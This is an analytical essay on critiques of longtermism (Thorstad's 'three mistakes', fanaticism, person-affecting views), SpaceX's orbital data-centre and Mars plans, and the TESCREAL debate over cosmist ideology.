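Thorstad (2023) grants longtermists the total view and the use of expected value, but argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they still greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk.

The first mistake Thorstad describes is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad points out that this cut has to be to the total risk over the billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times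 higher.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the EA Forum's discussion of the paper that a donation doesn't have to make all the later centuries safe, because they might become safe anyway. If the chance of that is one in a million, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of lasting the full billion years by one in 100 million, which matches the risk reduction Bostrom assumed. Ord added that such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for some 500 million years.

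The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk, the danger from everything a given project does not address. If humanity escapes a pandemic only to die in a war a century later, preventing the pandemic saved far fewer future lives than it seemed to. With a constant risk of 20% a century, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives falls to 4 × 10¹⁰. Their figure for AI safety would then drop from 100 lives per $100 to 0.04, not much better than bednets achieve. Thorstad also reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, one version of which put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. With 20% background risk, and counting only the risk the programme removes this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for global health charities.

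This objection also changes Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay. If the risk stays at 20% a century, civilisation can expect to last only about five more centuries, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five years rather than ten million. A ten-year pause in AI development that cut the risk by one point would no longer be justified. If the danger never passes, the high risk that people often cite for slowing AI down is instead a reason to develop it sooner.

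To avoid this conclusion, they have to believe that risk is high now but will soon fall a long way and stay low, which is called the time of perils hypothesis. *Duration of the time of perils*, an EA Forum page, lists the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for this view: settlements in space would survive a disaster on any one planet, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Ord considers it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high forever. He notes that even a 1-in-400 chance of humanity lasting as long as the nautilus would add more to its expected lifespan than the million years assumed in the biosecurity estimate.

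The third mistake, which longtermists often make, is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites demographers who calculate that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. He also tests a far more optimistic model, in which people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk then beats global health spending as long as background risk stays below about 1.3% a century. If each colony instead spends a thousand years growing before it sends out settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

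In the discussion that followed *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that low fertility will not last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad had already replied to the first point that birth rates are falling even in the most fertile groups, and that children often do not share their parents' attitude to large families. He largely agrees about digital minds, which could come much closer than humans to filling the available space if they wanted to expand.

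In the same discussion, Trammell argued that longtermists had answered Thorstad's important points before he made them, and gave asteroid monitoring as a case to which Thorstad's objections to the scope of longtermism do not apply. Trammell later accepted that a direct reply would have been worthwhile, and said that most people who might have written one had moved on to AI. The academic debate has continued, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes essays by both supporters and critics.

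Thorstad calls his approach "shedding zeros". Longtermists tell him that they can accept any one of his objections, since losing a factor of a million hardly matters when the stakes are 10²⁴ lives. He doubts that they can accept all of them together. But the losses multiply in full only if the objections are independent, and they probably are not. Aligned AI that kept civilisation safe for millions of years could also create huge numbers of digital minds, so a single favourable outcome would avoid all three objections. Longtermists with even a 1% credence in that outcome can keep most of their zeros, although nearly all the value then comes from one unlikely possibility.

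### Tiny chances of vast futures

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always accepts such gambles. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

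They reply that refusing the gamble also has a drawback. A sure benefit can be exchanged for a far larger one that is very slightly less likely, and the exchange can be repeated. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but enough of them lead to the fanatical gamble. Anyone who refuses that gamble must therefore hold that, at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

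They also argue that the chances of averting catastrophe are not that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk is not considered fanatical. A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. They concede that the case is weaker for a single donor, whose $10,000 might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of doing so.

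That reply covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe, not the chance that a vast future follows. If most of the expected value comes from a 0.01% chance that people settle the galaxy, the chance that society's billion dollars prevents the catastrophe and people then settle the galaxy is one in a billion. Ord suggests that critics would do better to press this point than to dispute the estimates. They could accept the estimates as averages and question whether averages are the right guide when so much depends on extreme cases.

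Greaves and MacAskill say that a decision-maker who gives extra weight to bad outcomes has even more reason to prevent extinction. Richard Pettigrew disagrees in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which defends a decision theory of that kind. A galaxy full of suffering would be worse than extinction, so someone cautious enough about that possibility could prefer no future at all.

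### People who would never exist

On a person-affecting view, failing to create happy people harms nobody, so the absence of the 10³⁸ lives doesn't count as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument about extinction may then fail. They point out that AI could also lead to a populous but badly run future. In that case a great many people will exist either way, and the stakes are how well they live.

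Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it leads to a different set of people. On a strict person-affecting view, a bad future therefore wrongs none of its inhabitants, because they would otherwise never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible, partly because it would also remove most of the reason to limit climate change. Looser versions compare the populations of the two possible futures as groups, so the better-run future can count as better. Elliott Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that both versions have unacceptable implications.

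Someone who rejects Thornley's argument can still care about AI safety for the sake of people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, which include a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. If the chance is 1%, the figure is 0.08, about three times as many as bednets. So the case for working on AI safety may not depend on the cosmic future.

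Bostrom warned in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care much more about speed than a total utilitarian would. If no one alive today will benefit from space colonisation, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life on average, a harm he ranks alongside poverty and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will benefit, for example if ageing can be halted, below about 1%. They might then live for billions of subjective years, as long as the technology arrives before they die. This argument resembles Andreessen's complaint that slowing AI down causes deaths. Bostrom returned to the question in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

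About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk would mean 80 million deaths in expectation. On these rough assumptions, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with Bostrom's ten million years.

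## Technology billionaires and the multiplanetary future

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, shares the longtermists' concern about extinction and hopes to guard against it by settling Mars. He also wants civilisation to use far more energy and computing power, as accelerationists do. He combined the two aims in a February 2026 memo about SpaceX's purchase of xAI, his artificial intelligence company.

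### The memo and the prospectus

Scientific American reported that Musk signed the memo and SpaceX posted it on its website. The magazine also gave a reported value of $1.25 trillion for the combined company. Musk wanted to move AI data centres into orbit, where the Sun nearly always shines and nobody has to find electricity or cooling water for them. In a passage quoted by Universe Today, he calls a million data-centre satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" and says they will help to ensure a multiplanetary future. The link is mostly financial, since Musk expects orbital data centres to pay for bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and eventually expansion into the universe, according to TechSpot.

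SpaceX had already used the Kardashev line in its 30 January application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The FCC (2026) repeated the line in its notice inviting public comment on the application.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, defines a Type II civilisation in its glossary as one that harnesses its star "to power unprecedented growth and sustain the civilization's existence", whereas Kardashev's own definition specified no purpose for the energy. SpaceX tells investors that living on one planet exposes humanity to threats it cannot control, and that settling others would provide "species-level redundancy". In one sentence, the company promises Kardashev Type II status, unprecedented economic expansion and a contribution to safeguards against "existential risk".

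SpaceX had a commercial reason to describe the future in this way. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026) describes an offering of about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in total. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that an earlier filing included warnings that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars might never make commercial sense. US law requires such warnings, and they also protect companies from lawsuits, so they do not show that SpaceX privately expects to fail. But the company's promises deserve similar caution, because it made them while it had shares to sell.

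### From a million satellites to the Sun

Musk's near-term figures are consistent, since a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts a year. The hard part is launching that much. By March 2026 SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in total. Starship, the rocket it is developing for the job, should carry 100 tons in its current version, so a million tons would take 10,000 flights a year, or more than one an hour. *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the constellation, also gives only 70 kilowatts per ton for the first satellite design, compared with the memo's 100.

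The same page gives an average of 120 kilowatts for each satellite, so a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts. That is about 120 times the power of SpaceX's present AI data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. It would raise humanity's total power use by about 0.6%, but it is only about three parts in ten quadrillion of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

Musk's larger numbers depend on building satellites on the Moon. *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, from the newsletter of Andreessen's investment firm a16z, explains that lunar soil is roughly 20% silicon and 10% aluminium, the main ingredients of solar cells and satellite frames. Because the Moon has weak gravity and no air, an electromagnetic track called a mass driver could launch finished satellites into space without rockets. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* reports an estimate that this could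 add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year and capture a "non-trivial" share of the Sun's power.

At the top of that range, 10¹⁵ watts a year, ten years of launches would add 10¹⁶ watts, which is Sagan's figure for Type I. At the same rate, reaching one per cent of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, would take 3.8 billion years.

| Power added | Watts | Sagan score, including present use |
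|---|---|---|
| A million Starmind satellites | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.73 |
| One year of lunar production | 10¹⁵ | 0.90 |
| Ten years of lunar production | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| One per cent of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 |

Even the ten-year figure assumes that no satellite ever wears out. With a constant rate of launches, the working total stops growing once failures match replacements:

maximum power = power added each year × average life of a satellite

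If the satellites lasted five years, roughly the design life of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, the total would level off at 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, half of Sagan's Type I. SpaceX warns investors that it could not easily repair computers in orbit and would have to keep launching replacements.

Musk's plan to harness the Sun's output therefore depends on factories that build more factories. If lunar production doubled every ten years and nothing wore out, the satellites' power would reach 1% of the Sun's output in about 280 years. Musk writes of "self-growing" lunar bases, so he probably has something like this in mind, but then his claim depends on the growth rate, which can't be worked out from his figure of 1,000 terawatts a year.

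### What the company has to show for it

On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX conditional permission for the whole constellation. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Adding the last 500,000 in two years would require 250,000 satellites a year, whereas SpaceX's factory in Redmond was making about 70 a week in February. The FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere. Objectors included the American Astronomical Society and two competitors, Viasat and Amazon Leo.

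Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the decision as part of America's lead in "the era of super intelligence". His framing is closer to the national race that Basu describes than to arguments about the fate of the universe.

SpaceX has regulatory approval to launch orbital data centers, but its hardware is not ready. The company is building a satellite factory in Texas, and Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* puts the first launch in late 2027. Starship was still making test flights in mid-November, as a photograph in Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) shows.

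SpaceX has also tied Musk's pay to this vision. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that he will receive the full award of a billion shares only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) valued the shares at $165 billion in June and suggested that the award may have served partly to stir excitement about the share sale. According to Arise News, a second award requires 100 terawatts of computing in space, about five times humanity's current power use.

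### Bezos and Altman

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, wants humanity to expand into space for the sake of growth, rather than as insurance against catastrophe. At a Blue Origin event in May 2019, he imagined a trillion people living around the Sun, enough for a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. They would live in giant rotating habitats like those the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. A trillion is a hundred times the population that Bostrom assumed for an average star in his smaller estimate.

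Like accelerationists, Bezos began his argument with energy. He argued that if energy use kept growing at about 3% a year, people would need to cover the Earth with solar panels within a few centuries, so they must choose between rationing energy and expanding into space. But he wants to move heavy industry off the Earth so that the planet stays pleasant to live on. In 2016 he said that he disliked the idea of going into space to have a backup planet. His case for expansion therefore does not depend on Mars being a usable refuge.

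Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said much less. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he guessed that data centres would eventually cover much of the world, then wondered whether it might make more sense to build a Dyson sphere around the solar system. He gave no date or numbers. This was a passing thought about where to put computers, too slight to infer a philosophy from.

### Musk's links to longtermists

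Musk has public links to longtermists, some of them financial. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced that he was giving it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute chose 37 projects to fund, and the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre led by Bostrom.

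In August 2022 Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's popular book on longtermism, as "a close match for my philosophy". The two men already knew each other. Text messages released in the lawsuit over Musk's purchase of Twitter show that MacAskill had offered that March to introduce Musk to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then a major funder of longtermist projects. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who, unlike Musk, does not run a rocket company, has been the largest steady donor to longtermist work.

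These records show that Musk had contact with longtermists and agreed with them on some points, but not that they shaped what he built. Greaves and MacAskill's figures support spending on AI safety, whereas Musk has spent most on rockets and on developing AI. SpaceX's AI business made $7.7 billion in capital investments in the first three months of 2026, more than 700 times his gift to the institute. Musk could answer that a careful developer is the best safeguard against careless ones. Many longtermists who work at AI companies make the same argument, but it is hard to test because any developer can claim to be careful.

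### Mars as insurance

According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, Musk also told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that people needed a refuge on Mars in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would simply follow them there.

Hassabis was probably right that moving to Mars would not protect people from a hostile superintelligence. A radio signal reaches Mars in under 25 minutes, and an AI that controlled Earth's industry could send machines there as easily as people can. Fortune reports that SpaceX hopes to send uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028, with humanoid robots from Tesla, Musk's car company, possibly among the first loads. Settlers would also depend on computers for breathable air, so an AI would have more systems to seize there than in a remote farming village on Earth.

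Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which are judgements rather than measurements, give a rough sense of how much insurance would remain. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in 10,000 from all natural causes together, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10 from AI. A settlement that could survive without Earth might outlast every natural disaster and, say, half of the engineered pandemics, since the months-long journey would act as a quarantine. It would then cut the total risk by about 1.7 percentage points, almost all of it from pandemics. On these numbers, asteroid impacts are a weak reason to settle Mars, and engineered pandemics are a much stronger one.

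Musk's plan to fund the settlement by selling AI computing could cancel the settlement's benefit. If those sales brought dangerous AI closer and raised that risk from 10% to 12%, humanity would be worse off with the settlement than without it. The increase is only an example. Nobody knows the real effect, but a longtermist would still want an estimate before counting Starmind as a contribution to safety.

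A Mars settlement would also protect humanity only once it could make everything it needs, including medicines and computer chips. Until then, a catastrophe on Earth would kill the settlers too, but more slowly. Musk's pay award, as Bloomberg describes it, requires a million permanent inhabitants but doesn't require that they be able to survive without Earth. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of even sending people to Mars by 2030. If dangerous AI arrives in the next decade or two, it will come before the settlement can support itself.

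Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, examine the practical obstacles to settling Mars in *A City on Mars* (2023). Nobody knows whether people can conceive and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. The soil contains toxic salts, and settlers would have to live mostly underground to avoid radiation. In the early 1990s eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, and organisers had to pump in extra oxygen. A self-sufficient city would need to run a much larger closed system indefinitely, with no one outside to help. The Weinersmiths also argue that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after a nuclear war or severe climate change. This suggests that shelters on Earth could provide much of the same protection for far less money.

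Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, is more hopeful. In *The New World on Mars* (2024), he argues that a shortage of labour would make settlers inventive, and that they could pay for imports by selling their inventions to Earth. This is a reasonable account of how a settlement might fund itself, but such trade would not help a refuge, which has to survive after the imports stop.

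Supporters can also object that waiting will not reveal how children grow in low gravity, so somebody has to go and find out. The Weinersmiths partly agree. They want decades of research on reproduction, sealed ecosystems and space law before a large group settles all at once. Small crews could do some of that research, so the two sides disagree mainly about when to send families.

### Whether expansion would add to the danger

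The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make existential catastrophe more likely even if the engineering worked. Part of his case is that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could push another onto one, a point Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro had made in 1994. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so the technology creates opportunities for disaster that nature does not. If Ord's figure is right, a chance of misuse above one in a million per century would exceed the natural risk.

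Defenders of planetary protection reply that an asteroid is a bad weapon because it would take years to arrive, astronomers would probably see it coming, and a state that wanted to destroy a city already has missiles. This argument is fairly convincing for today's governments. It is weaker for a future settlement on Mars or among the asteroids, because its people would not be living on Earth.

Deudney's broader worry is political. Settlements would want independence, and rivals could use enormous amounts of energy as weapons with little fear of suffering the damage themselves. Life in a sealed habitat, where one saboteur could kill everyone, would favour strict rulers. Over many generations the settlers might change until they no longer saw people on Earth as their own kind. They could also develop technologies that Earth had agreed to ban. Deudney supports continuing to use space for science,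 environmental monitoring and arms control, but would put off colonisation.

His argument depends heavily on how far apart the settlements are. Great distances make surprise attacks harder and give enemies less to fight over, but they also make it harder to enforce a treaty or tell what another settlement is building. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar case against colonisation in 2018, and Ćirković answered the next year that colonisation remains humanity's only long-term option. In the long run he has to be right, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

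That deadline leaves plenty of time. By Bostrom's estimate of how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, waiting a thousand years would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by even 0.0001 percentage points. But Musk argues that the chance to leave Earth may not last, because a civilisation can lose the ability to build rockets. This is a better reason for urgency than asteroids, and it is close to the accelerationists' fear of permanent stagnation. However, it only supports preserving that ability, which takes much less than a city of a million people on Mars.

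Deudney's argument also weakens one reply to Thorstad, Carl Shulman's suggestion that space settlements would help reduce existential risk. If Deudney is right, those settlements could keep the risk high, and longtermists would have to rely more on aligned AI to keep peace between the settlements.

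## The critique that both belong to one cosmist ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue that longtermists and accelerationists belong to the same movement. In their view, both groups want a civilisation of enhanced or artificial minds spread across the universe, and they disagree mainly about how carefully to pursue it. If that is right, it is not surprising that Musk draws on both.

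Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and defended it in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym lists seven ideologies in roughly the order they appeared. The dates below come from Globaia's digest of the paper.

| Ideology | Beginning | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to surpass human limits |
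| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good |
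| Longtermism | late 2010s | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

### What Gebru and Torres claim

Gebru and Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) lists their sources as writings by leading figures in the field, journalists' investigations of organisations and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good for tracing where an idea came from, but much less useful for finding out how many people hold it.

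Gebru and Torres begin by tracing the bundle to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation and by their own choice. They place transhumanism in that second wave and treat the rest of the bundle as derived from it or closely related to it.

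They also argue that old prejudices survived. Their evidence includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians, including Bostrom, ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Torres complains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that he did not withdraw the claim about race. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom also listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among existential risks. He thought, however, that evolution was too slow for this to matter before other technologies overtook it. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a score for its members that took IQ into account and gave little credit for work on poverty.

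These records are damaging to the people and organisations concerned. But *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, makes the larger claim that such attitudes "remain widespread" within the movement to build AGI. Establishing that would require a survey comparing the people who build AI with, say, other engineers.

The critics' account of hope and fear seems stronger. In the bundle's stories about AGI, a well-made system brings paradise and a badly made one kills everyone. In both stories AGI is the most important thing anyone could build, so a person who fears it has a reason to build it first. The history of several AI companies fits this account. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Altman has said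 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless, and raised money from backers with ties to effective altruism.

Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Ideology and profit may explain different periods. When DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, few investors expected AGI to make money soon, so the founders' beliefs explain a good deal. Once AI products were selling, companies had a reason to continue regardless of what their founders believed.

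Gebru and Torres think the race to build AGI causes harm whether or not AGI ever arrives. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, and that companies that talk about extinction draw attention away from the workers and users they are harming now. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose. The merit of that advice depends on the engineering, so someone could accept it without accepting their claims about Julian Huxley.

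### A quarrel within one family

The First Monday paper concerns the drive to build AGI in general. Torres discussed effective accelerationism separately in a Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written shortly after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across and puts accelerationists and effective altruists an inch apart on it. Torres places the field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms, about three feet from both.

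Torres lists differences between accelerationists and longtermists but thinks the resemblances matter more. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero" and trusts markets to deal with any remaining danger, while longtermists take the danger seriously and want governments to regulate. Verdon also wants to maximise energy use, whereas longtermists want to maximise value. But both Verdon and MacAskill fear stagnation. MacAskill also writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and he draws from this "a moral case for space settlement". In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord adds a fourth type to the Kardashev scale, a civilisation commanding 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which would score 4.06 by Sagan's formula.

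Torres probably reads too much into the appendix, since describing a scale doesn't amount to recommending that humanity climb it. Better evidence comes from people who have changed sides. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 with the stated mission of accelerating AI, and later concluded that AI would be lethal. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the dispute over Altman, describes himself as "basically e/acc" about everything except attempts to build human-level AI. Neither had to give up hope of a vast technological future to oppose the race, because they only had to raise their estimate of the probability that AI would be lethal.

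Torres seems right that many people in the two camps hope for the same thing. But although the camps are close together on the map, one has people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and the other has people who want to ban it. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, so a map based on attitudes to a ban would put Torres close to Yudkowsky and far from Verdon.

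### Cosmism from Fedorov to Goertzel

Cosmism is much older than the date given for it in the table. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and an Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's "common task" was to abolish death and use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. The Earth would be too small for them all, so people would have to settle other worlds. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked. In 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. He also expected perfected beings to spread through the cosmos and painlessly eliminate lower forms of life, to spare them from suffering.

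Historians have documented that Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov, but it is less clear how much of Fedorov's philosophy he adopted. Neither called himself a cosmist. Soviet writers began grouping them with others as "Russian cosmists" in the 1970s, so this label, like TESCREAL, came from people looking back for a pattern.

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who took part in the Extropian movement, connects Russian cosmism to modern technology. He borrowed its name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), in which he predicts that people will merge with technology, upload their minds and develop "spacetime engineering". He also co-edited the first book on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and did much to spread the term. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, had worked at Goertzel's company and went on to co-found DeepMind. It is therefore fair to say that a self-described cosmist helped make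 AGI a research goal. Torres goes further in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, tracing the whole movement to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

Some direct evidence links effective accelerationism to cosmism. Verdon has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, and the cosmist writer Giulio Prisco has welcomed e/acc as a new instance of the same spirit. In 2022 Jezos and bayeslord used the phrase "the will of the universe", which is also the title of an essay Tsiolkovsky published in 1928. This is the most striking parallel, but it may be a coincidence, since Verdon names Jeremy England as his source, not Tsiolkovsky.

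Longtermism's arguments come mostly from utilitarian philosophy rather than cosmism, especially from Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also end all future history. Bostrom does connect the two traditions, since he was an active Extropian in the 1990s. But Fedorov believed in a duty to the dead, whom longtermists regard as beyond help, and he did not base that duty on adding up the welfare of possible people. "Cosmist" describes Verdon and Goertzel fairly well, but MacAskill's views only resemble cosmism.

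### Objections to settling space

A critic can reject the label and still think that filling the universe is a bad goal. Torres argued in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that it would probably lead to war. Like Deudney, Torres expected that settlers would grow apart and that distance would make peace hard to enforce. Each civilisation would then have reason to strike first, for fear that another was about to.

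Bostrom estimated how many lives would be lost for each second that space colonization is delayed. Torres took the opposite view and called "every second of delayed colonization" immensely desirable. In the magazine article *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concluded that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) accepts that any plan for space should consider the risk of vast suffering, but finds Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely unpersuasive. He worries more that people will believe it and delay or prevent a flourishing future. The argument that settlements would strike first does look weak, because an attacker would have to destroy every settlement able to retaliate and might wait decades to learn whether the attack had worked.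 That makes extermination less likely, but a war could cause enormous suffering without it.

Some of the sharpest opposition to space expansion comes from people close to longtermism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that space colonisation would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control, for instance by spreading wild animals to other worlds. The center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose outcomes are possible futures, some of them terrible. These writers accept that the numbers at stake are astronomical but still doubt that humanity should expand, so they are hard to fit into an ideology whose defining goal is expansion.

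Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, makes a different objection in *Astrotopia* (2022). She compares today's space companies with the Christian empires that claimed the Americas. Both, she argues, treat distant land as empty, theirs to use, and the place where a troubled people will be saved. Space enthusiasts usually reply that the Moon and Mars have no inhabitants to dispossess. Rubenstein answers in part that lifeless places may have value of their own, and that some Indigenous peoples regard the sky as part of their country. She also worries about who would own the settlements and who would do the work, a concern that readers could share even if they find that answer hard to accept.

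Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combines several of these complaints in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that appeals to billionaires because it reduces every problem to one of technology, makes them richer and promises an escape from death. He also thinks that much of the promised future, including cities on Mars and uploaded minds, is scientifically implausible. A belief's usefulness to rich people helps explain why they hold it but doesn't show that it is mistaken, so Becker's case depends mostly on his scientific objections.

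Critics of the cosmic future return most often to the charge that it crowds out people who are alive now. Torres sets Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible digital people beside the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty. If lives simply add up, then raising the chance of that future by

1.3 × 10⁹ / 10⁵⁸ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁹

counts for as much as the lives of all those poor people together. A 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper suggested that, to begin with, one could often ignore an action's effects over its first hundred or even thousand years. Molly White, in *Effective obfuscation*, makes a similar complaint about both camps. She argues that by assuming AGI is just around the corner, they leave little room to discuss exploited workers or biased algorithms. The assumption looks a good deal less fanciful at the end of 2026 than it did when White wrote, but more capable AI does not make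 those workers' complaints any less real.

### Replies from inside the bundle

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, answers in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that hardly anyone acts on such calculations. Brennan points out that philosophers generally treat tiny chances of enormous prizes as a paradox to solve. People who work on AI risk mostly expect dangerous AI within decades, and think it has a substantial chance of killing people alive now. Large funders in effective altruism also divide their money between present and future people. This seems a fair description of what most of them do, though the score that marked people down for working on poverty shows that longtermist priorities have sometimes affected how an organisation treats its members.

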